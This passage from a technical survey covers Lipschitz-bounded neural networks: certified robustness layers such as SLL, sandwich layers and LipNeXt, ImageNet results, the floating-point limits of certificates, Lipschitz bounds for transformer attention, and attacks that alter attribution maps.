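The slope condition that LipSDP uses, $\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0$, gives $\Delta v^\top\Delta z\ge\|\Delta z\|^2$. The definition of the spectral norm gives $\|W^\top\Delta z\|^2\le s\|\Delta z\|^2$. Substituting both,

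$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2\le\|\Delta x\|^2-\frac4s\|\Delta z\|^2+\frac4s\|\Delta z\|^2=\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

With one input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$. A ReLU layer of this form can therefore preserve the length of the gradient without being linear. But the gradient reverses direction at zero, so explanations can still change abruptly.

The guarantee depends on $\|W\|_2$, which the published algorithm estimates with one step of power iteration per update during training and 100 steps at inference. If the estimate is 1% too low, the one-input layer has a slope of $-1.04$ instead of $-1$.

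A related layer, SLL, gives each unit its own scale:

$$f(x)=x-2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b).$$

Here $T$ is a diagonal matrix for which $T-W^\top W$ is positive semidefinite. The same proof works with $T$ in place of $s$. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced SLL, shows that a single condition of this type underlies spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL.

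The sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, puts the activation between two matrices:

$$f(x)=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\big).$$

$\Psi$ is a trainable diagonal matrix with positive entries, and a Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ with $AA^\top+BB^\top=I$. Wang and Manchester prove that chains of these layers can represent exactly the feed-forward networks that meet a given LipSDP bound. Training can therefore search over all such networks with ordinary gradient descent, without solving a semidefinite program.

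They tested how much of the permitted slope each design could use by fitting each one to a square wave. The wave jumps between 0 and 1, so a steeper slope fits it better. The table gives the steepest slope they found as a percentage of the proven bound.

| Proven bound | Sandwich | SLL | AOL | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 77.2% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 45.2% | 72.8% |
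| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 47.9% | 64.5% |

With a bound of 1, each orthogonal layer reached at least 99.1% of its bound, but the whole network reached only 74.1%. Wang and Manchester attribute this gap to bounding the weights and activations separately. In their sandwich network, the proven bound of 1 was nearly tight, but the product of the layers' spectral norms was 65.9. A check based only on layer norms would therefore have overestimated the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 66.

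Sandwich layers also need fewer parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters had a certified robust accuracy of 24.7% at 36/255, compared with 23.0% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network was slightly ahead, at 36.5% to 35.3%, but it had nine times as many parameters.

SLL covers residual blocks with a single inner layer. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to blocks with several inner layers and reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets. These results don't yet show whether the gains hold for large image classifiers.

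### Training for large margins

A tight bound gives a useful certificate only if the margin is large, and the standard cross-entropy loss is poorly suited to producing one. An ordinary network can lower this loss by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, analyse the case of two classes, where a single score $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, $|f(x)|$ is itself a certified radius. With labels $y=\pm1$ and a temperature $\tau$, the loss is

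$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau yf(x)}\big).$$

The temperature $\tau$ determines the certified radius at which training effectively stops increasing an image's margin. Most software sets $\tau=1$. An image on the decision boundary then has a loss of 0.69, and a correctly classified image with a certified radius of 36/255 has a loss of 0.63. The loss gradients for the two images are almost equal, so training can give up accuracy on difficult images to increase the margins of easy ones. At $\tau=100$, the second image has a loss below one in a million, so increasing its radius would barely reduce the loss.

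Béthune and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches zero, training maximises the average signed score, and that the resulting classifier can do barely better than chance even on classes that don't overlap. As $\tau$ grows, training approaches the highest accuracy on the training data but doesn't encourage large margins. With a suitable $\tau$, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

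Other losses include the desired radius explicitly. For a 1-Lipschitz network with several classes, the hinge loss $\max(0,\sqrt2\,\epsilon-M)$ is zero once the margin $M$ is large enough to certify radius $\epsilon$. GloRo training gets a similar effect from its extra "not certified" class, and a refinement called EMMA adjusts the scores of all the rival classes so that training accounts for attacks towards any of them. Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore puts less weight on images whose margins are already large, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

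These settings make it hard to compare layer types. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, a large AOL network had 71.6% ordinary accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, while BRONet, Lai and colleagues' block-reflector network, had 81.6% and 42.5%. The training loss may explain as much of this difference as the layers do. AOL's loss includes a temperature, and Brau and colleagues note that raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy.

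### The dispute over expressiveness

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that the layerwise bound leaves networks too weak. They measured perturbations by the largest change to any input value and multiplied the matching matrix norms. They proved that if a ReLU network of one input has a product bound of $k$, the sizes of its slope changes plus the absolute slopes at its two ends add up to at most $2k$. ReLU never raises this total, and each layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm. For $|x|$ the total is $2+1+1=4$, so a network that computes it needs a product bound of at least 2, although the slope of $|x|$ is never larger than 1.

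A ReLU network therefore needs a product bound of at least 2 to compute $|x|$. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and $-1$ and nine turns has a total of 20, so it needs a bound of at least 10, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. Huster and colleagues extend the limit to spectral norms by assuming that the spectral norm never exceeds the norm they used. This is false for the column $(1,1)$, which has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$ and a norm of 1 in their sense. But a separate theorem by Anil and colleagues shows that a ReLU network with a spectral-norm product of 1 can't compute $|x|$.

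Huster and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies them all correctly with a certified radius of $c/2$. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away, which allows a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the usual 36/255. The function they construct would probably do badly on new images, but it shows that a Lipschitz constraint doesn't in itself prevent correct classification with a large certified radius.

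The first response was to change the activation. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region. Sorting the outputs of two such networks gives the maximum and minimum of their functions, and enough of these operations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. For Euclidean input distances, the proof limits the length of each row in the first matrix and the sum of absolute weights in each row of the later ones. Anil and colleagues left open whether the result also holds when every matrix has spectral norm 1. Their proof doesn't cover that case because stacking two such matrices can produce a norm of $\sqrt2$.

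ReLU is less of an obstacle than it seemed. According to Brau and colleagues, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves the same kind of result for residual ReLU networks, the family that includes CPL and SLL. Brau and colleagues know of no general result for networks with several outputs.

Béthune and colleagues instead pointed out that a classifier's decisions depend only on which score is highest, so dividing all the scores by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decisions. To show that training can find complicated boundaries, they fitted a 1-Lipschitz network to CIFAR-100 images with random labels and reached 99.96% accuracy.

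This settles the question for ordinary accuracy but not for certified accuracy. Dividing a ResNet's scores by a product bound of $10^{40}$ also gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier, but its certified radii are as vacuous as before. For a given decision boundary, the best 1-Lipschitz score is the distance to the boundary, which has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. The limit that Huster and colleagues identified holds for ReLU networks under a product bound, and GroupSort removes it. The remaining question is how much certified accuracy these networks reach in practice after training, and ImageNet is the hardest test so far.

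### From LiResNet to LipNeXt

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reported the first non-trivial deterministic guarantees on ImageNet. Its network, LiResNet, keeps the branch of each residual block linear and applies the activation outside the block. The block computes $x+Wx=(I+W)x$, so its Lipschitz bound is $\|I+W\|_2$ instead of $1+\|W\|_2$. For $W=-\tfrac12I$, these bounds are 0.5 and 1.5. LiResNet estimates the norms by power iteration and uses their product as the network's Lipschitz bound during training, while BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions.

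Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, remove both the convolutions and the conversion from an unrestricted matrix. Their optimiser works on orthogonal matrices directly. At an orthogonal matrix $X$ with loss gradient $G$, the skew-symmetric part of $X^\top G$ describes how to rotate $X$ to reduce the loss. With step size $\eta$, a basic update is

$$X\leftarrow X\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta}{2}\big(X^\top G-G^\top X\big)\Big).$$

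The exponential is orthogonal, so the new $X$ is too. LipNeXt combines this idea with the Adam optimiser. Its printed algorithm leaves out the multiplication by $X^\top$. Without that step the exponent is generally not skew-symmetric, so an implementation needs to restore it.

An exact matrix exponential is slow to compute, but the updates in a large network are small. If the root-sum-square of the exponent's entries is below 0.05, LipNeXt keeps only the power series terms up to the square, and it adds further terms for larger updates. Below 0.05, one update can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. Ten thousand such updates could add up to 0.2%, so LipNeXt uses a singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch to reset all the singular values to 1. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

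LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts that move some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, wrapping around at the edges. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails on very small images. For example, the kernel $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ preserves every length on a signal of three values. For a 3 × 3 kernel on images at least five pixels wide and high, a short argument fixes the proof. Preserving lengths requires shifted copies of the kernel to be perpendicular. If the kernel had two or more non-zero entries, we could shift one copy so that its first non-zero entry met the other copy's last and no others overlapped. Their dot product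 would be the product of those two entries, which is not zero, so the copies wouldn't be perpendicular.

One LipNeXt block computes

$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big).$$

$R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices that mix channels, $S$ is the shift, and $p$ is a learned value for each position. The activation takes the absolute value of 75% of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Taking absolute values of half the channels would be equivalent to MaxMin after a rotation. A final pooling step computes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions. The block has the general layout of a transformer but omits attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

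The additions in the block don't affect distances, and every other operation preserves lengths at almost every input. The Jacobian of each block is therefore orthogonal, and so is the product of the Jacobians of 32 or 128 blocks. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with a quarter of the channels shifted, 79.0% with all of them shifted and 62.2% with none shifted.

Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy and then certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. LipNeXt's two columns come from separately trained networks because the radii are so different.

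| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

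LipNeXt leads in every column, but much of its advantage comes from size. At radius 36/255 it certifies only 0.5 points more than the BRONet trained with generated images, and it has about 23 times as many parameters. At radius 1 the only model to compare it with is a LiResNet about 40 times smaller. CIFAR-10 without extra data is a fairer test of the design. There, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 71.2% at 36/255, and a BRONet with 68 million certified 70.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet the gap was larger, 32.0% against 29.0%.

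The design's main benefit may be that larger versions take relatively little computation to train. LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers, while LiResNet occasionally overflowed and BRONet needs arithmetic with complex numbers. An ImageNet epoch on eight H100 processors took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. In October 2026, LipNeXt was still the newest image classifier covered in Brau and colleagues' tutorial on these networks.

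### What more depth achieves

Hu and colleagues also trained networks of different depths, each with 2,048 channels, on 400 ImageNet classes and measured their certified accuracy at radius 1.

| Blocks | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

In an ordinary network, 128 blocks would make the product bound useless. Here the deepest network's certified accuracy is 4.4 points higher than the shallowest's, which is strong evidence that length-preserving layers solve the problem of bounds that loosen with depth. But most of the gain comes by 32 blocks, and certified accuracy doesn't improve after 64.

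Adding width helps more than adding depth. Going from 32 to 128 blocks quadruples the number of parameters and adds 0.6 points of certified accuracy. Doubling the width at 32 blocks also quadruples the parameters but adds 3.8 points, from 26.2% to 30.0%. Among networks with about a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

The exact point where depth stops helping is uncertain. For the network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, *LipNeXt* reports a certified accuracy of 26.8% in the depth comparison but 28.9% in the comparison at a billion parameters. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is larger than most of the differences between successive networks in the table. If the higher figure is right, certified accuracy was still rising after 64 blocks, though more slowly than it rose with width.

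More data helps too. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with generated images, seven methods of controlling the layers all reached certified accuracy between 76.4% and 78.3% at a radius of 36/255. Block reflectors scored highest, 0.2 points above an ordinary penalty on the Lipschitz bound.

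### Checking that the guarantee holds

A network that is 1-Lipschitz in theory can exceed that bound when implemented. While testing their library, Boissin and colleagues found that a published activation function lacked a factor of $1/\sqrt2$, which made its Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. Using it in ten layers would raise the network's bound to 32. Brau and colleagues describe an exploit of GloRo's reference code in which the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

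Rounding can make a certificate false even when the code that issued it is correct. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) constructed networks that violate their certificates, which a formally verified program had issued using exact arithmetic. The proof covers a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to get false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To fix this, Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole ball of perturbations and allows for it in the certificate.

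Rounding error is a particular concern for LipNeXt because its 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. An engineer can recompute the norms of the final matrices in high precision and use their product as $L$, but that doesn't account for rounding while the network runs.

### The price and the size of the guarantee

The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50. Training for radius 1 lowers LipNeXt's accuracy to 41.0%, with only 22.4% certified. The loss of accuracy is much smaller on easier data. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% ordinary and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of the gap on ImageNet therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the task rather than a fixed reduction in accuracy from being 1-Lipschitz.

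The main alternative to 1-Lipschitz networks for Euclidean perturbations is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names the two approaches as the current state of the art. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs thousands of runs per image, compared with one for a 1-Lipschitz network, and smoothing's guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

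Both radii used on ImageNet are small. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, and a perturbation of 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. A radius of 1 is enough to change a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum. Brightening the whole photograph by one level moves it a distance of 1.52, more than either radius, and rotating or cropping it usually moves it much further.

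## Applying Lipschitz bounds to transformers

Most language models and many image classifiers are transformers. The layerwise product bound needs a finite factor from every layer, and a standard transformer's attention layers don't have one. Researchers have built transformers with finite bounds, and limiting their weights made training more stable. But the most accurate language models among them have bounds far too large to certify anything, and the models with small bounds are either tiny or much less accurate.

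### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average over all $n$ tokens:

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}P_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt d}.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are trained matrices, and $d$ is the number of entries in $Qx_i$. The softmax function turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

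Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, but each attention score multiplies two tokens together, so its slope with respect to one token grows with the size of the other. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant. In the simplest case, every token is a single number, the query, key and value matrices all equal 1, and one token is zero. That token's scores are all zero, so it gives every token the same weight. The derivative of its output with respect to itself is then the variance of the tokens plus $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and the variance has no upper limit.

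For the three tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, this derivative is $(2s^2+1)/3$, which is 67 at $s=10$ and 6,667 at $s=100$. At $s=100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 0 to about 99, because its weight on the token at 100 rises from a third to more than 99%. Adding biases to the queries $Qx_i$ and keys $Kx_j$ doesn't make the derivative bounded.

### Bounded tokens and long sequences

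Attention does have a finite constant if the tokens can't grow without limit, and the normalisation layers in most transformers keep them within a fixed size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for tokens of length at most $R$,

$$L\le\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2R^4(4n+1)+n},\qquad A=\frac{K^\top Q}{\sqrt d}.$$

The bound grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose every token puts all its attention weight on the same token. With $V=I$, moving that token by $\delta$ moves each of the $n$ outputs by $\delta$, so the whole output moves a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt n\,\delta$. A matching lower bound shows that the worst case grows at this rate, except for extremely long sequences.

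The growth rate is settled, but the constant is still uncertain. For 100 tokens with $V=I$, $A=-cI$ and $cR^2=100$, Castin and colleagues' upper bound is about 3,500 and their lower bound is about 10. This value of $cR^2$ is at the low end of what they found for a similar quantity in trained models. They also give a bound that doesn't depend on sequence length, but it grows exponentially with $\|A\|_2R^2$ and is about $10^{89}$ here.

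Jacobian norms have been measured in the attention layers of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, on text extracts of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the norms grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. On sequences constructed to be difficult, they grew as $\sqrt n$. In the trained GPT-2, growth could be even faster, apparently because longer extracts produced token vectors with larger norms. If the $n^{1/4}$ trend continued, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would roughly triple the Jacobian norm.

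### A local bound from the attention weights

These bounds ignore where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include it. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the weights of token $i$ in a vector $p_i$, they prove that

$$\|J(X)\|_2\le\|V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|M(p_i)\|_2\Big),$$

where $M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ is the Jacobian of softmax. Its norm is at most $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. This is ½ when two tokens share all the weight equally, $1/n$ when all tokens share it equally, and zero when one token has it all. On a large vision transformer, the formula was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier one.

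For the three tokens 0, 10 and $-10$, the true Jacobian norm is about 67. The bound from Yudin and colleagues is about 134, and the bound from Castin and colleagues is about 625.

The new bound takes a maximum over tokens, so a single token that splits its attention between two others can keep it high. Even when every token attends to just one other, $\|P\|_2$ can be as large as $\sqrt n$. The bound also applies only to the Jacobian at one input, so a certificate would require the bound's largest value over the ball of perturbations.

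Yudin and colleagues used the softmax term as a training penalty, which improved resistance to attacks in tests on small image datasets. But pushing this term towards zero also makes the part of the gradient that trains the attention scores vanish.

### Replacing the parts that have no bound

The alternative is to change the architecture so that every part has a finite bound for all inputs. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, $-\|Qx_i-Kx_j\|^2/\sqrt d$, and require $Q=K$. A distant token gets almost no weight, so it can't suddenly dominate the average. For three scalar tokens with all projection weights equal to 1, their bound is 4.9 however far apart the tokens are. The bound still grows slightly faster than $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sequence length.

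This change reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained to predict text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the dot-product transformer failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the distance-based one trained at 18, the most that fit on one processor. The best test loss was 1.017 for the dot-product transformer and 1.008 for the distance-based one. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound made shallow models clearly worse, but a 16-layer model scaled this way reached a test loss of 1.029.

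LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the cosine of the angle between query and key instead. The size of the vectors no longer matters, but a vector close to zero can reverse direction after a tiny change. A small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator keeps the slope finite, but it can still be very large. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and weight matrices of norm 1, LipsFormer's formula gives a Lipschitz bound of about 390 million for one attention layer in a typical configuration. The official code sets $\epsilon$ to zero, which may rule out any finite bound.

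Layer normalisation has the same problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so its slope grows without limit as the entries become equal. With two entries, it maps $(0.001,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ and $(0,0.001)$ to $(-1,1)$. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, and if that constant is $10^{-6}$, the slope can reach 1,000. LipsFormer's replacement, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean never lengthens a vector, so only the layer's learned scale factors can increase distances.

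Two further changes come from Large and colleagues (2024). The first divides the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. If the entries of the query and key have a root mean square (RMS) of 1, their dot product lies between $-d$ and $d$, so the scores lie between $-1$ and 1. This limits how selective attention can be, because one token's weight can be at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times another's. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, no token can receive more than about 0.7% of the total weight. Sharper attention needs larger queries and keys, which raise the bound.

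The second change, like the one in Parseval networks, averages each residual branch with its shortcut. With $N$ blocks, each computes

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)x+\frac1N\,g(x).$$

If every branch $g$ has Lipschitz bound $C$, the whole chain has a Lipschitz bound of at most $e^{C-1}$ at any depth. For $C=2$ and 24 blocks, the product of the block bounds is about 2.7, compared with $3^{24}\approx2.8\times10^{11}$ for ordinary residual blocks.

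### Bounding the whole transformer

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) make both of these changes and remove layer normalisation. They measure a token's size by its RMS and a sequence's size by the largest RMS among its tokens. For weight matrices, they use the spectral norm rescaled to match these measures, which for a square matrix is equal to the ordinary spectral norm.

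Their attention has a small Lipschitz constant only when the tokens are small, so the calculation goes through the network twice. The first pass finds a limit $a$ on the size of the tokens at each layer, starting from 1 at the input. The second pass updates the Lipschitz bound $L$ at each of the $N$ residual connections:

$$L\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)L+\frac1N\,L_{\text{block}}\,L.$$

For a block of two dense layers, $L_{\text{block}}$ is the product of their norms, because the network divides its GELU activation by the activation's steepest slope, 1.1289. The printed formula divides by 1.1289 again, which makes the bound slightly too low. For an attention block whose four matrices all have norm $c$, $L_{\text{block}}$ is $c^4a^2$ if $ca\ge1$.

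With every norm at 1, neither $a$ nor $L$ rises above 1. With every norm at 16, the limit on token size grows about sevenfold per residual connection on average, and each attention block multiplies the Lipschitz bound by a factor that scales with the square of this limit. Over 24 connections, the bound reaches roughly $10^{275}$. About 220 of those 275 orders of magnitude come from the growing limit on token size.

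### Capping the weights under Muon

Weight norms are easier to keep below a cap with Muon than with AdamW, a standard optimiser. AdamW can change a weight matrix by an unpredictable amount in one step. Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so an update's norm is at most about the learning rate $\eta$. With ordinary weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each step then multiplies the weight norm by $1-\lambda\eta$ and adds at most $\eta$, so a norm that starts below $1/\lambda$ stays there.

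Newhouse and colleagues designed a more selective method, the spectral soft cap, which mainly shrinks the large singular values. After each Muon step it applies two polynomials to every singular value $\sigma$:

$$\sigma\mapsto\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3,\qquad\text{then}\qquad\sigma\mapsto\sigma+\alpha\sigma^3.$$

Like the Parseval step, this takes only matrix multiplications. The method chooses the smallest $\alpha$ that brings the largest possible singular value back to the cap. Suppose the cap is 2 and a step of 0.1 has raised one singular value to 2.1. With $\alpha\approx0.031$, that value returns to 2, while a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.4999. Rescaling the whole matrix would have reduced the 0.5 to 0.476.

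Across 2,400 training runs of small image classifiers and transformers, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW, both with weight decay and with spectral normalisation. Two image classifiers had the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%, but the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon classifier also lost accuracy more slowly under adversarial attack. Because the two classifiers differ in both optimiser and constraint, these differences can't be attributed to the optimiser alone.

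For AdamW, the most competitive method was the "spectral hammer", which resets only the largest singular value at each step. It can't guarantee that all singular values stay within the limit, because several may grow past it in the same step.

### What the constrained models achieved

The smallest language models predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. A three-block transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A larger public baseline had a loss of 1.47, though it used a different optimiser and may not have been well tuned. Allowing a bound of about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20.

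The main test used a model with 145 million parameters and text from the internet. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest single activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
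| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
| LipsFormer design | none during training | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a cap of 16 matched the baseline's accuracy, but it trained on four times as much text.

The caps clearly helped training, since the constrained models trained stably without layer normalisation or the other usual safeguards, while the same architecture without caps diverged. Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a related method that limits the query and key weights. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that small activations could also make low-precision arithmetic easier. Part of the drop in the largest activation from 148,480 to 160 probably comes from the architecture, though. Another baseline without caps, whose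 design was closer to that of the constrained models, had a largest activation of 1,464 and an accuracy of 37.4%.

The bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to provide a useful certificate. If the most likely token leads by 5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000, the certified radius is about $10^{-266}$, far smaller than any rounding error. The small activations suggest that the bound is very loose, since the calculation allows for tokens far larger than any the model produced. But replacing those limits with the measured maximum of 160 would still give a bound of around $10^{107}$, which would no longer be proven. Small activations also don't prove that the network is insensitive, because a function with small values can still be steep.

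Even the bound of 10 gives little protection. With the same lead of 5, it certifies the prediction only against an RMS change of up to about 0.0016 in the vectors that represent the input tokens. Those vectors have an RMS of 1, so two unrelated ones are about 1.4 apart, and the guarantee doesn't cover replacing a single token. The Shakespeare model does better because its vocabulary has only 65 characters. A bound of 2 and a lead of 5 certify its prediction against a change of up to about 0.22, which covers small numerical noise on every token but not replacing one character with another.

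Spectral normalisation also let the weight norms exceed their cap by around 10%, so a certificate has to use the final norms.

### Whether any transformer has a useful certificate

Some vision transformers with attention have non-vacuous but weak certificates. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) compares certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255. CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023) uses the distance-based attention of Kim and colleagues. The LipShiFT model keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts, as LipNeXt later did. The LiResNet figures come from an improved version trained with generated images.

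| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT (with attention) | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT (no attention) | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| LiResNet (no attention) | 78.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, CertViT's ordinary accuracy was 36.3% and LipShiFT's was 36.2%, so the difference there is almost entirely in the certificates. However, LipShiFT's figures need checking, because Menon and colleagues reduce its Lipschitz bound to account for dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. The reduction is valid only if the finished network scales down its activations by the same factor, which most current software doesn't do.

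Work on language models in 2026 has not closed the gap. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in one chosen token, the query, at any context length. For changes to the rest of the context, it guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is finite. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) multiplies layer bounds to argue that a transformer with bounded inputs has a finite constant, but this argument does not show whether the constant is small enough to use. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses a Lipschitz-based optimiser to help language models learn artificial languages and does not aim to produce a certificate.

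In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, so it can still give a vision transformer a probabilistic certificate. For text, Brau and colleagues point to a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance by the number of edits. Edits reflect how text changes better than small shifts in every token's vector do, but the method applies to convolutional text classifiers.

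## Training for robust attributions

A Lipschitz bound on a network's outputs does not prevent abrupt changes in its gradient, so stable explanations need separate training. Researchers have proposed several training methods since 2019. These generally make explanations harder to change with known attacks, but none has a proven limit on how much the explanations can change. Ordinary adversarial training, which aims only at stable predictions, often achieves much of the same improvement.

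### Attacks that change only the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that a small change to an image can greatly alter its heat map without changing the predicted class. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran this attack on a photograph of a windflower. The network still classified the altered photograph correctly, but only one of the original top 1,000 features by Integrated Gradients score remained in the top 1,000.

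The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x)\big)\quad\text{with the predicted class unchanged,}$$

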